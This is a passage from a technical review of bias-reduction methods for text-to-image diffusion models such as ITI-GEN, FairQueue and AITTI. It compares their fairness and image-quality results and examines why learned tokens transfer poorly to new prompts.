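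But the hard prompts for smiling are close to the base prompt and still give an almost perfect split, so closeness to the base prompt can't fully explain the loss of fairness. ITI-GEN's training can't converge on prompts like these because their direction alignment loss is 0.38. The conflict is probably between staying close to ordinary language and matching the photographs, which supports Teo and colleagues' criticism of the training objective even if pose and accessories aren't the cause.

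The loss also ignores the separate token outputs that the denoiser receives, and no threshold would fix that. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that forcing the overall embeddings together didn't prevent the drift in long token sequences.

A fairly simple way to separate these explanations would be to train ITI-GEN's tokens to match the difference between the two hard prompts for smiling instead of the difference between photographs. If dogs and cartoons still appeared, that would rule out the photographs as the cause.

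### Why the FID scores disagree

Zhang and colleagues report that ITI-GEN improves on the plain model's FID, but Teo and colleagues report the opposite. Both generated images with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compared them with FFHQ portraits using the same software library. *LightFair* used version 1.5.

| Source | Images compared | Plain model | ITI-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | CelebA tokens | 67.4 | 60.4 |
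| Amsterdam reproduction | CelebA tokens | 78.3 | 54.9 |
| *LightFair* | Gender | 275.1 | 246.6 |
| Teo and colleagues | Gender | 76.9 | 78.9 |
| Teo and colleagues | Smiling | 76.9 | 88.6 |

The choice of attributes probably explains most of the conflict. FID depends on variety as well as quality, so tokens that add older people or people with glasses can make the generated set more like FFHQ even if some of the pictures are worse. Tokens for smiling add much less variety, so the damage to the images has a larger effect on FID than the added variety does.

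Zhang and colleagues report the same score, 60.4, for their headline result and for three-vector tokens in their experiment on gender and eyeglasses, so the headline result may come from that combination. This would fit Teo and colleagues' results, in which ITI-GEN scores better than the plain model only on combinations of attributes. It scores 72.6 for gender and young together and about 65 with more attributes, compared with 76.9 for the plain model, but it is worse than the plain model in all nine single-attribute cases.

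FID also tends to be higher when it is computed from fewer images. The original experiments used around 5,000 images per score, while 500 starting noises and two prompts give about 1,000. This difference can account for some of the gap between the two plain-model scores, 67.4 and 76.9. The combinations probably used more images because they have more prompts, which would lower their FID. Image count can't easily explain why ITI-GEN scores worse than the plain model for smiling. If the plain model's score came from one image per starting noise, it used fewer images than ITI-GEN's, which would have raised the plain model's FID.

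The reference data may differ in two further ways. Teo and colleagues call their FFHQ set "fair", which could mean they balanced it. They also trained the tokens on 200 photographs per category, while Zhang and colleagues' default is 25. Neither paper isolates the effect of these differences on FID.

*LightFair* supports the view that FID can improve while picture quality falls. In its gender comparison, ITI-GEN had a better FID than the plain model but lower text alignment (28.4 against 29.3) and a lower score on AS-R (4.36 against 4.78), another quality measure where higher is better. The human preferences are the most trustworthy evidence of damage to individual pictures, and they leave little doubt that it occurs for smiling and high cheekbones.

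### FairQueue on Stable Diffusion 3

Teo and colleagues ran all their learned tokens on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and tested version 3 with hard prompts only. Fu and colleagues later compared FairQueue with other methods on Stable Diffusion 3, using prompts covering 100 professions. A fairness score of 1 means an even split. MUSIQ is a model that rates a picture's visual quality without a reference image, and higher scores are better.

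| Method | Gender fairness | MUSIQ | Race fairness | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 0.167 | 0.574 | 0.193 | 0.574 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.270 | 0.528 | 0.214 | 0.530 |
| FairQueue | 0.197 | 0.621 | 0.118 | 0.631 |

As before, ITI-GEN's tokens lower quality and FairQueue more than restores it. But FairQueue raises the rarer gender's share only from about 8% of the people to about 10%, and it makes racial balance worse than with no intervention. Assuming only one of the five racial groups has more than an even share, that group's share rises from about 85% to 91%. When Fu and colleagues tried to balance gender and race together, the gender score fell to 0.057, which means the rarer gender made up about 3% of the people.

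These results don't necessarily mean that FairQueue fails on newer models in general. FairQueue depends on ITI-GEN's tokens, and it isn't clear that Fu and colleagues' version of ITI-GEN matches the original. Stable Diffusion 3 processes text and image together in joint attention layers instead of using cross-attention, so amplification needs adapting. Fu and colleagues also generated the images in 28 steps instead of 50, which may call for a different switching point.

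The tuning may also have contributed. Fu and colleagues chose each method's settings on 20 other professions to maximise the average of fairness, text match and MUSIQ. For FairQueue, a late switch or weak amplification could raise that average by protecting quality, even if it worsened balance. Scores for several switching points would show whether a better compromise was available.

### What FairQueue leaves unchanged

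Teo and colleagues acknowledge that attributes are still entangled in FairQueue, so changing one can unintentionally change others. This is expected because the method uses ITI-GEN's tokens unchanged. If the token for "bald" also encodes "man", FairQueue amplifies both.

The results for age suggest that starting with the base prompt does not protect against this, because the person's main features are not yet fixed when the tokens start. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the plain model put more than 99% of headshots in one of the two age categories, yet FairQueue still gets an almost even split with tokens that start at step 10. If apparent age can still change that late, gender probably can too. The obvious test would be to run FairQueue on the bald and not-bald tokens, but nobody seems to have done so.

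The method also still needs dozens of labelled reference images for each category. Christopher Teo, the paper's first author, adds in a plain-language summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute that current approaches require someone to define the attributes in advance, which works poorly when attributes are fluid or overlap.

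## AITTI: tokens that do not name a category

ITI-GEN learns separate tokens for "woman" and "man", and users get a mixture by switching between the two prompts. Other methods try to get the mixture from a single prompt that always contains the same learned token. The random starting noise determines whether the image shows a woman or a man, so nobody has to choose a category for each image. Keeping the model near an even split with one token is harder than making it produce only women, and so far the splits are less even than ITI-GEN's.

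### A fairer word for "doctor"

The idea goes back to Textual Inversion, which learns a new "word" for an object from three to five photographs. Gal, Alaluf and colleagues (2022) introduced the method in *An Image is Worth One Word* and briefly tried using it to reduce bias. They learned a single vector from a small, diverse set of images of doctors, to use in place of the word "doctor".

Training adds random noise ε to one of the images and has the denoiser predict that noise. Only the new vector changes, in whatever direction lowers the denoising loss:

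L_denoise = average of ‖ε − f(x, t, c)‖²

As in the guidance formula, f is the denoiser, x is the noisy image, t is the step, and c is the encoded prompt. Here, c contains the new vector. The doctors in the images vary, so a vector that fits only some of them gives large errors on the rest.

The evidence is a set of uncurated sample pictures. Gal and colleagues see more diversity of gender and ethnicity in them than in pictures generated with the ordinary word, but they give no counts. They used an earlier model than Stable Diffusion 1.4, and learning one word took about two hours on two graphics cards.

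A new word learned for "doctor" doesn't work for "plumber", so every job would need its own training run. The new word can also combine poorly with the rest of a prompt. In experiments on objects, Gal and colleagues found that vectors farther from those of real words capture more detail but combine less well with other words. Using two or three vectors per object instead of one made them harder to combine with other words, without a clear gain in likeness.

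### Why a fixed token tends to push one way

Hou, Li and Loy (2024), in *AITTI*, tried a more general version on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They learned one "gender-inclusive" vector to place in front of any job title, instead of a new word for each job. They tested it on ten jobs that weren't in the training set, five that the model usually draws as men and five as women.

For the female-dominated jobs, the KL divergence fell from 0.440 to 0.272. If every job in the group had the same split, that would be a change from about 93/7 to 85/15. For the male-dominated jobs, it fell only from 0.517 to 0.415, or from about 96/4 to 92/8 under the same assumption.

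A token that shifts every prompt by the same amount can't balance occupations that are skewed in opposite directions. Suppose the model draws 90% of doctors as men and 90% of nurses as women, and the token multiplies the odds of a woman by nine. Doctors are then split evenly between men and women, but the odds for nurses rise from 9:1 to 81:1, so almost 99% of them are women.

Training on too few jobs encourages this kind of push. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *De-stereotyping Text-to-image Models through Prompt Tuning*, trained a short prompt to balance attributes such as gender and race, and reported that it also worked with new prompts. According to Hou and colleagues, though, it transferred only to new cases that were biased in the same direction as the training case. Shen, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, add that the test was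 small, with one training occupation and two new ones. If a token has to balance only doctors, a push towards women is the simplest solution, and training does not penalise its effect on nurses.

Hou and colleagues likewise conclude from their own retest that the fixed token simply produces more men. The numbers don't quite fit that, because a pure push towards men would have made the male-dominated jobs worse, and they improved too. The odds of the usual gender roughly halved in both groups, from about 22:1 to 12:1 for the male-dominated jobs and from about 13:1 to 6:1 for the others. So the token seems mostly to have weakened the link between job and gender, perhaps with a slight lean towards men. However, KL doesn't measure the direction of the imbalance, so a job that flipped from mostly women to mostly men would appear hardly to have improved.

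The fixed token also changed the meaning of some words. With the token in the prompt, the people drawn for "chief" no longer resembled those the model draws without it. Hou and colleagues concede that the new pictures weren't wrong, because "chief" is a broad term, but a token for gender balance shouldn't affect which meaning of a job title the model draws.

The token's position probably matters. ITI-GEN's tokens come after the base prompt, where they can't affect CLIP's outputs for the earlier words, whereas a token placed before "chief" changes the output for "chief".

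### How AITTI adapts the token to the job

AITTI replaces the fixed token with one that a small network computes for each occupation. Hou and colleagues assume that an occupation's vectors already contain information about which gender the model associates with it. A network that takes those vectors as input could then learn to shift "software developer" and "flight attendant" in opposite directions.

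The prompt goes through these steps:

1. The user's software puts a placeholder in front of the occupation, as in "a photo of a ___ firefighter". The placeholder's vector starts training as a copy of the vector for "individual", a word that Hou and colleagues found to be naturally inclusive.
2. The mapping network, a transformer with four blocks, takes this vector and the vectors for "firefighter" and outputs a new vector of 768 numbers.
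3. The new vector replaces the placeholder's, and the whole row goes through CLIP's text encoder to the denoiser as usual.

The text encoder and the denoiser stay fixed during training.

The training images come from Stable Diffusion 1.5 itself. For each of 24 occupations, Hou and colleagues generated 20 images per category and filtered out those without a valid face. That makes 960 images for gender, 960 for age (young and old) and 2,880 for race (six categories). The model can usually draw a female firefighter when the prompt specifies one, so AITTI in effect uses the images that hard prompts produce to train a prompt that names no category.

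With the denoising loss alone, the token could pick up anything that helps to predict these images, including backgrounds and uniforms. The anchor loss is meant to limit it to the attribute. It compares two predictions for the same noisy image:

L_anchor = average of ‖f(x, t, c_inc) − f(x, t, c_anchor)‖²

Here c_inc encodes the prompt with the inclusive token, and c_anchor encodes "a photo of a female firefighter" if the training image shows a woman or "a photo of a male firefighter" if it shows a man. What the two prompts share, such as the firefighter's uniform, mostly cancels out. The full loss is L_denoise + w · L_anchor, where w is a fixed weight.

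Training AITTI takes 3,000 steps, or about an hour on one A100 graphics card. ITI-GEN needs only minutes because it never runs the denoiser during training.

### How one prompt can give both women and men

The anchor loss seems to ask for the impossible, since the same prompt has to match "female firefighter" in one training step and "male firefighter" in the next. The solution depends on the noisy image. Over many steps, the prediction that minimises a squared error is a weighted mean:

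f(x, t, c_inc) = P(woman | x) · f(x, t, c_female) + P(man | x) · f(x, t, c_male)

P(woman | x) is the probability that the picture under the noise in x shows a woman. Suppose, for illustration, that at one position the model predicts +1 with the "female" prompt and −1 with the "male" prompt. Early in generation, x is almost pure noise, so both probabilities are one half and the best prediction is 0. Later, a woman might be 90% likely, which makes the best prediction 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The ideal prompt is therefore neutral at first and then reinforces whichever category has begun to appear. Which category appears depends on the starting noise.

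On a balanced set of images, the denoising loss has roughly the same ideal solution as the anchor loss. The anchor loss gives a cleaner training signal because its target is another prediction, which leaves out the part of the noise that no prompt could help to predict.

*Fair Text-to-Image Diffusion via Fair Mapping* presents a rival method, which adds a small linear network to change the encoded prompt. Hou and colleagues say the network moves the prompt to the middle of the prompts for all the categories. They object that fairness should mean an equal chance of each category, not an equal distance from all of them.

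A single vector can't reproduce the ideal prediction exactly, and guidance magnifies any remaining bias toward one category. In an idealised model where the second text has no bias of its own, guidance raises the odds to the power λ. A prompt with a 55/45 split has odds of 1.22, which become about 4.5 when λ is 7.5, giving a split of 82/18. Real generation follows this rule only loosely, but the rule suggests why it is hard to get an even split from one prompt. The same effect helps ITI-GEN, because each of its prompts is supposed to produce only one category.

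Two other papers link the lack of variety to how strongly the prompt steers the image. Um and Ye (2024), in *Minority-Focused Text-to-Image Generation via Prompt Optimization*, attribute the focus on typical images largely to guidance. *Unlocking Intrinsic Fairness in Stable Diffusion* (2024), which has the same senior author as the de-stereotyping work, Sungroh Yoon, identifies "excessive bonding" between the prompt and the diffusion process as a key source of bias. It perturbs the encoded prompt to loosen that bond, which requires no training.

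### Gender results and the comparison with ITI-GEN

On the ten jobs from the retest, AITTI lowered the KL divergence to 0.144 for the male-dominated jobs and 0.122 for the female-dominated ones, which correspond to splits of about 76/24 and 74/26. The two groups are now almost equally far from an even split, and the mapping network was intended to do this.

The main test covers 24 jobs that weren't in the training set, with 100 images each and CLIP as the labeller. Lower KL is better, and text alignment, where higher is better, comes from the gender test:

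| Method | Gender KL | Race KL | Age KL | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.358 | 0.597 | 0.232 | 0.282 |
| Fixed token | 0.259 | 0.807 | 0.311 | 0.278 |
| Ethical intervention | 0.167 | 0.603 | 0.226 | 0.276 |
| Fair Mapping | 0.117 | 0.372 | 0.382 | 0.234 |
| AITTI | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.217 | 0.279 |
| ITI-GEN | 0.008 | 0.370 | 0.156 | 0.275 |

For gender, AITTI moves the typical split from about 90/10 to 75/25, while ITI-GEN reaches about 56/44. Hou and colleagues expected ITI-GEN to do better because it specifies a category for each image, and they grouped it separately, with methods that rely on naming the category or on knowing the bias in advance. ITI-GEN doesn't require knowing the bias, though, because it uses its two prompts equally often whichever gender the model favors for a job.

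Fair Diffusion, which steers each job towards its less usual gender, does need that knowledge and scored only 0.242. At least in this comparison, AITTI achieves better balance with less information.

Fair Mapping's gender balance is slightly better than AITTI's, but its pictures match the prompt much less well, and some no longer show the occupation. It also has the best FID in the gender test (222.8, against 272.4 for AITTI), another case where a better FID accompanies less useful pictures. Ethical intervention tends to produce pictures of several people, perhaps because the model includes different groups in one image.

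Hou and colleagues also switched the two components of AITTI on and off:

| Components | Gender KL | Race KL | Age KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither (fixed token) | 0.259 | 0.807 | 0.311 |
| Anchor loss only | 0.182 | 0.354 | 0.400 |
| Mapping network only | 0.398 | 0.809 | 0.258 |
| Both | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.217 |

Hou and colleagues describe the mapping network as the core of their method, but on its own it makes gender balance worse than the plain model's 0.358. The anchor loss alone improves gender balance, and adding the network to it improves the balance further. For age, the network lowers the KL with or without the anchor loss. For race, the anchor loss alone gives the best result. Hou and colleagues suggest that the network has little to adapt to there because most occupations lean towards white people.

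AITTI needed only a single vector as its inclusive token. With two or three tokens, the KL divergence for gender rose to about 0.157, and the other attributes changed little. ITI-GEN, by contrast, often failed to produce the attribute with fewer than three vectors per category.

AITTI also helped with longer prompts, though less than with the job title alone. When Hou and colleagues added "drinking coffee", "reading a book" or "listening to music" to the prompt, AITTI improved gender splits from between 90/10 and 92/8 to between 82/18 and 85/15. Text alignment hardly changed.

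AITTI reports results for one other image model, Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the gain was also smaller. The gender KL fell from 0.417 to 0.307, equivalent to a gender split going from about 92/8 to 87/13. The KL for race and age barely changed.

### Race, age and combined tokens

AITTI barely improves the age balance. It lowers the KL from 0.232 to 0.217, which moves the split from about 83/17 to 82/18, and a slightly different labeller could easily cancel or reverse that change. Hou and colleagues correctly count this as the best age balance among the methods that name no category, but two of the other three, Fair Mapping and the fixed token, made the balance worse than in the plain model.

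For race, the KL fell from 0.597 to 0.363. The maximum for six categories is 1.79, so the imbalance fell from about a third of the maximum to a fifth. CLIP assigned the race labels, and Hou and colleagues don't correct them for errors. They also introduced the race token only after the first 10 of 25 steps, which worked better for six categories. By then the base prompt has set the outline of the picture, much the same approach as FairQueue's prompt queuing. The reduction therefore reflects the combined effect of the token and the delay.

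The near tie with ITI-GEN on race is weak evidence about either method. ITI-GEN had no race tokens, so Hou and colleagues used its six skin-tone tokens and then sorted the pictures into racial groups: White, Black, Asian, Middle Eastern, Indian and Latino Hispanic. An exactly even spread over the skin tones wouldn't give an even spread over these groups, a limitation they acknowledge.

Users can put several of AITTI's tokens in one prompt without training them together, which avoids ITI-GEN's exponential growth in training time. The results are mixed:

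| Tokens in the prompt | Gender KL | Race KL | Age KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.358 | 0.597 | 0.232 |
| One at a time | 0.130 | 0.363 | 0.217 |
| Gender and race | 0.152 | 0.314 | – |
| Gender and age | 0.157 | – | 0.285 |
| Race and age | – | 0.569 | 0.208 |
| All three | 0.142 | 0.593 | 0.227 |

Results for race improve when the gender token is added to the race token, but adding the age token removes nearly all of the gain for race. With all three tokens in the prompt, only gender is clearly better than in the plain model. Hou and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tokens combine well in most cases and may even strengthen each other.

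These scores also measure each attribute separately, so they can't show whether every combination appears, as with ITI-GEN's "bald" tokens. ITI-GEN at least has a prompt for each combination, even if the prompt sometimes fails.

### Training on the finished pictures

AITTI computes its losses on one denoising step at a time, and its training does not measure the proportions of women and men in the finished images. Shen and colleagues instead generate whole images, compare these proportions with a target, and adjust the model to reduce the difference, using their distributional alignment loss.

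One training step for gender works like this:

1. The model generates 24 pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the probability that each shows a woman.
2. A calculation draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution and assigns them to the pictures in the way that requires the least change overall.
3. Averaging over all possible draws gives each picture a probability that it should show a woman.
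4. If one category has a probability of at least 0.8, it becomes the picture's target, and the loss is the classifier's error on that target. The other pictures have no target.

With two categories and an even split, this amounts to sorting the 24 pictures by the probability the classifier assigns to "woman". The top ten get the target "woman", the bottom ten get "man", and the middle four get no target. If only two of the pictures show women, the loss pushes the eight pictures of men closest to the border towards "woman" and leaves the clearest pictures of men as they are. Two further losses keep each picture similar to the one the original model makes from the same noise and keep the faces realistic.

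To lower this loss, training has to follow the effect of a change through about 20 denoising steps. The exact gradient multiplies the effects of all these steps together, so its size and variance explode. In a test with a single target image, training with the exact gradient had not lowered the loss at all after 1,000 iterations. Shen and colleagues therefore use an adjusted gradient that ignores how each step changes the next step's input and gives every step the same weight. Training with this gradient lowers the loss.

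They applied the method to different parts of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The first option is the closest to an inclusive token, as it trains just five vectors in front of the prompt and leaves the model unchanged:

| Trained part | Gender bias | Similarity to the original pictures |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | – |
| Five learned tokens | 0.24 | 0.70 |
| Text encoder | 0.23 | 0.77 |
| Denoiser | 0.22 | 0.90 |
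| Text encoder and denoiser | 0.17 | 0.80 |

The bias score is the difference between the shares of women and men, averaged over 50 jobs that weren't in training. A score of 0.67 means an average split of about 84/16, and 0.24 means 62/38. With 60 pictures per job, a perfectly balanced model would score around 0.10 by chance, so the five tokens' score of 0.24 is only about 0.14 above a balanced model's.

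Training the denoiser gave the best scores but damaged skin texture in some faces. It also produced pictures that the classifier labeled as one gender but that looked like the other to the lead author. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the prompt or the text encoder.

The five tokens appear to do better than AITTI. If the ±0.19 that Shen and colleagues report is the standard deviation across jobs, their result corresponds to an average KL of about 0.05, compared with AITTI's 0.13. The comparison is rough because the jobs, prompts and labellers differ, but the gap is large.

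It also counts against the argument behind AITTI, because these five vectors are the same for every job. A fixed token can apparently balance jobs that lean in opposite directions. The text encoder mixes the vectors with the job title that follows them, so their effect can vary from job to job. Shen and colleagues also trained on 1,000 occupations, compared with 24 for Hou and colleagues, and used a loss that counts finished pictures and so penalises overcorrection. The retest's fixed token may have failed because of its training rather than because it was fixed. AITTI's own ablation also suggests this, since the anchor loss improved the fixed token's gender result from 0.259 to 0.182.

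The drawback is computing time. Shen and colleagues' main gender experiment took about 48 hours on eight A100 cards, or 384 card-hours, compared with one card-hour for AITTI. Kim and colleagues also optimised their tokens through the sampling process, which Hou and colleagues criticise for needing a lot of computation and memory.

A loss based on counts can target any proportions, not only equal ones. In another experiment, Shen and colleagues trained add-on weights in the text encoder to make 25% of the people old and 75% young while balancing gender and race. The average share of old people was 24.8%. Before training, the average was already 20.2%, but the share varied widely between jobs, and senators, for instance, were always old. Training reduced the standard deviation from 26 percentage points to 9. They set the age target separately within each group of gender and race because the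 model could otherwise have met it with young white women and old Black men. Nobody has reported whether training five tokens alone could achieve this.

### Searching for unusual pictures

Um and Ye's method, MinorityPrompt, learns a token at the end of the prompt while the picture is being generated. At intervals, it adjusts the token to make the unfinished picture less typical of what the prompt usually produces. It needs no reference images, categories or classifier.

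The method measures how typical a picture is by adding noise to the model's current guess at the finished picture and having the model reconstruct it from the original prompt. Common features survive this, while rare ones tend to disappear, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual picture. The method adjusts the token to increase this error.

This would let a token adapt to any job without a mapping network. If the model nearly always draws young men for a prompt, an old man or a woman is unusual, and the search may lead to one. Um and Ye show examples in which "man" no longer means a young man and "woman" no longer means a white woman, on models that include SDXL-Lightning, a newer, faster relative of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

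They don't measure the shares of any group, and nothing in their method makes it stop at an even split. It could also make a picture unusual by changing the clothes or lighting but not the person. On SDXL-Lightning, the pictures became measurably rarer, but a score for how closely they resemble real images fell from 0.52 to 0.39. This may be acceptable to a user who wants variety, but the method has not been tested as a way to balance a particular attribute.

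### What each design lets the user control

The three trainable designs differ in what defines a category and what sets the shares:

| | ITI-GEN | AITTI | Shen and colleagues' tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| What defines a category | Reference images | Generated images and a word | A classifier |
| What sets the shares | How often each prompt runs | The mix of training images | The target in the loss |
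| Typical gender split on new jobs | 56/44 | 75/25 | 62/38 |

ITI-GEN gives the most control, because the user can change the share of each category by running its prompts more or less often. The other two designs must be retrained to change the shares. AITTI could in principle be trained on a 70/30 mixture of images, but Hou and colleagues tested only even mixtures.

Hou and colleagues argue that users may not know that a prompt is biased and shouldn't have to specify anything. AITTI doesn't require users to choose a category, but this is a smaller advantage than it sounds, because software can pick one of ITI-GEN's prompts at random for each picture without showing the user the choice.

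The single-prompt design has a clearer advantage when a picture contains several people. A "woman" token would presumably turn both people in "two doctors" into women. Shen and colleagues tested prompts for two and three people with a version of their method that trained the text encoder. For two people, the gender bias over all the faces fell from 0.43 to 0.18. The 0.18 was lower than the bias over the largest face in each picture (0.26), which suggests that many pictures showed a woman and a man together. Hou and colleagues don't report such a test for AITTI.

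ITI-GEN is better suited to fine categories because it needs only reference images. Zhang and colleagues criticise rival methods for needing category names. AITTI names no category in the user's prompt, but its anchor loss needs a word such as "female" for every training image, and no such word exists for the third of six skin tones. Shen and colleagues' loss needs no words, but it requires a classifier that can distinguish the categories. They merged FairFace's race categories into four broad groups because their classifiers confused some of them, and neighbouring skin tones would probably be at least as hard to distinguish.

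However, the anchor loss can use any encoded prompt that reliably produces the category, even if no word names it. ITI-GEN's learned prompts for the six skin tones could therefore serve as anchors. Training against them would produce one token that varies skin tone by itself, but the token could also inherit any proxy features and image damage from those prompts.

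## Doctors, firefighters and historical figures: using a token with a new prompt

ITI-GEN usually trains its tokens with one neutral prompt, such as "a headshot of a person". Training new tokens would take about five minutes per prompt, so Zhang and colleagues propose "train-once-for-all" generation, in which the user appends the trained tokens to a different prompt. They argue that this works because the tokens don't change the original prompt.

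The tokens' outputs depend on "doctor", a word that training never included, even though the encoder's output for "doctor" itself stays the same when the tokens come after it.

### Why a token can act differently beside new words

At each layer, CLIP's text encoder mixes each learned token with the words before it, so the same three token vectors produce different outputs after "person" than after "firefighter".

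The learned tokens also affect the positions after them. Stable Diffusion 1.4 pads every prompt to 77 positions, and a short prompt with three learned tokens fills only about a dozen. The text encoder's outputs for the padding also reach the denoiser, and they change when the learned tokens change.

ITI-GEN's losses apply only to the training prompt. The direction alignment loss makes the difference between "person, glasses" and "person, no glasses" match the difference between the two sets of reference images, but the corresponding difference for "doctor" may not match it. The semantic consistency loss keeps the full prompt close to "a headshot of a person", but no loss does the same for "a headshot of a doctor".

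Using a token with a new prompt can go wrong in two opposite ways. The new word may change the token's meaning, or it may have so little effect that the token adds everything it learned from the headshots to the image, whether or not that suits the prompt.

### Evidence from Textual Inversion

Textual Inversion offers better evidence on this mechanism, because people who learn a token for their dog want to use it in new prompts. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, found that learned tokens often have a length (norm) above 20, compared with about 0.4 for ordinary words. For a prompt like "a painting of [the dog] wearing a santa hat", the model may draw the dog but leave out the hat and the background.

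The reason lies in how each part of the encoder updates a vector x:

y = x + F(Norm(x))

Norm rescales x to a standard size before F computes the update, so the update has a limited size however long x is. For example, an update of length 1 at right angles to x turns x by 68 degrees if x has length 0.4, but by only 3 degrees if x has length 20. The layers therefore barely change the direction of a very long vector, and direction carries most of the meaning. The nearest neighbours of "apple" by direction include "apples", "fruit" and "pear", while its nearest neighbours by straight-line distance are unrelated fragments such as "altrin".

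Kim, Park and colleagues measured the effect in the encoder. Ordinary Textual Inversion tokens, which are long, turned by an average of 21.3 degrees per block, while tokens with a normal length turned by 33.5 degrees. The long tokens also lost information about their position in the sentence. A small classifier could always identify the position of an unmodified token from its normalised vector, but its accuracy was close to zero for the long tokens.

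Their remedy is to fix the token's length at a typical value for the vocabulary and train only its direction, pulling it slightly towards an ordinary word such as "dog". The resulting images match their prompts better than those from standard Textual Inversion and resemble the subject about as well.

*Descriminative-Generative Custom Tokens for Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports the same problem with the CLIP encoder that Stable Diffusion 1.4 uses. The learned token was more than 50 times as long as the average word embedding it was compared with, and it combined poorly with ordinary language. *Cross Initialization for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) shows examples in which images made with a Textual Inversion token for a face mostly reproduce the input photograph instead of showing the person in new styles.

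*CoRe* (2024) compares the encoder's outputs for the words next to a learned token with its outputs for those words in a prompt made only of ordinary words. Regularising the token over a set of prompts brings these outputs closer together and helps the token work in new contexts.

These results may not fully apply to ITI-GEN. Its tokens start at zero, and training uses different losses, so they may never become very long. Nobody seems to have published their lengths, although anyone with the code could measure them in seconds. Combining attributes could make the problem worse, because ITI-GEN adds the tokens, and the sum of four equally long vectors at right angles is twice as long as each of them.

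Word order also matters. In the dog example, "wearing a santa hat" comes after the learned token, so the encoder can pass the damage on to those words. ITI-GEN's tokens come last, so they don't change how the earlier words are encoded, but they still draw some of the denoiser's attention away from those words. If ITI-GEN's tokens are too long, the more likely problem is that "doctor" doesn't affect them and they keep adding content from the training headshots.

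### Tokens on job titles

The published tests on job titles vary a lot in what they measure:

| Prompt | Tokens | Tested by | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professor, doctor, worker, firefighter | 40 attributes | Zhang and colleagues | Balance scores, combined with "person" |
| Lawyer, pilot, musician and others | Various | Zhang and colleagues | Sample images |
| Firefighter | Age | Gallo Fernández and colleagues | Sample images, FID 152.94 |
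| Doctor | Gender | Gallo Fernández and colleagues | Sample images, FID 157.6 |
| Doctor | ITI-GEN's tokens, with and without FairQueue | Teo and colleagues | Sample images |

The scores in the first row look excellent, with a KL divergence for gender of 0.000002 over the five prompts. The images were apparently pooled, because this score matches a 501/499 split over all 1,000 images. It can't be the average of five separate scores from 200 images each, because even one 101/99 split would raise that average to 0.00001.

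Pooling can hide opposite errors, such as too many men among the firefighters and too many women among the workers. But the plain model's split over the same five prompts was about 89/11, compared with 57/43 for "person" alone, so most of these jobs are probably skewed toward the same gender. Large errors are therefore unlikely to cancel out so exactly.

The bigger problem is that Zhang and colleagues don't say whether they reused the "person" tokens to get these scores or trained new ones for each job. Their method allows both. If they trained new ones, the scores aren't evidence of transfer.

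The comparison by Hou and colleagues is a useful second test, in which ITI-GEN came close to an even gender split on 24 jobs. The gender tokens seem to work on a wide range of jobs, and the pictures still match their prompts. Gender is an easy attribute, though, and no comparable test counts how many pictures show each of six skin tones.

### What an FID of 150 means for a firefighter

Gallo Fernández and colleagues trained age and gender tokens on "a headshot of a person", then used the age tokens with "a headshot of a firefighter" and the gender tokens with "a headshot of a doctor". The images remained diverse, but their quality fell. The researchers describe the two FID scores as slightly higher, although both are nearly three times ITI-GEN's score of 54.86 on its training prompt.

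That comparison probably exaggerates the loss. The paper doesn't name the reference photographs for these two scores, but its other face results use FFHQ, a collection of Flickr portraits in which few people wear a helmet or a stethoscope.

A version of FID with only one image feature shows why this matters. If the generated images have mean μ₁ and spread σ₁, and the reference images have μ₂ and σ₂, the distance is

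(μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)²

Suppose the Flickr portraits have a mean of 0 and a spread of 10. A varied set of generated headshots might have a mean of 5 and a spread of 8, for a score of 5² + 2² = 29. Real, flawless photographs of firefighters might have a mean of 11, because of the helmets and uniforms, and a spread of 5, because they look alike. Their score would be 11² + 5² = 146.

Using fewer images may also have raised the FID scores. The FID of 54.86 comes from 5,040 images covering 40 attributes. If the firefighter test used 208 images, the number generated for each single attribute elsewhere, that alone would make its FID much higher.

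A fairer test would compare the tokens with the plain model on the same firefighter prompt and number of images, or use real photographs of firefighters as the reference. Gallo Fernández and colleagues similarly compared generated landscapes with landscape photographs instead of faces. Without such a baseline, the best evidence that quality fell is their own observation, and we can't work out from the two scores how much it fell.

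Teo and colleagues also added ITI-GEN's tokens to the prompt "a headshot of a doctor" and generated images with and without FairQueue from the same starting noise. In their samples, FairQueue's doctors look better and stay closer to the doctor the plain prompt produces. This makes sense because FairQueue adds the tokens only after the word "doctor" has set the picture's outline. But the paper reports no balance or quality scores for this test, and readers can't tell how typical the samples are.

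The paper describes the tokens as "pre-pended" to the new prompt, although its formula puts them at the end. Anyone repeating the test should follow the formula, because tokens placed before "doctor" would change how the encoder represents that word, much as AITTI's fixed token changed the meaning of "chief".

### Body poses, castles and a mountain

Moving tokens to another image model usually involves a new prompt too. Zhang and colleagues used the six skin-tone tokens trained with the prompt "a headshot of a person" in ControlNet, with a human pose as a second input. The skin tone changed as intended, but the style of clothing also changed.

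A headshot shows little of a person's clothes, so this side effect was hard to see in images made with the training prompt. A full-body pose leaves much more of the picture for the tokens to influence.

Gallo Fernández and colleagues had to write their own ControlNet code because the original authors hadn't released any. They used nine age tokens with "photo of a famous woman" and added a negative prompt to avoid black-and-white and sepia pictures. They attribute the unwanted changes in hair, clothing and skin tone to the reference images. The new prompt could also contribute. Running the same tokens with "a headshot of a person" in ControlNet would help separate the two causes.

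Landscape tokens have been used with prompts less like their training prompt than face tokens have. Zhang and colleagues applied their colourfulness tokens to "a castle on the cliff" and to a long prompt for an illustration of an alien pyramid, and both sets of samples range from dull to vivid. The Amsterdam reproduction used landscape tokens on Mount Katahdin, with an outline to preserve the scene's shape. Colourfulness and brightness may transfer more easily than facial attributes because they apply to the whole picture, but this is a guess, and the evidence is again sample images.

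### Prompts that already settle who is shown

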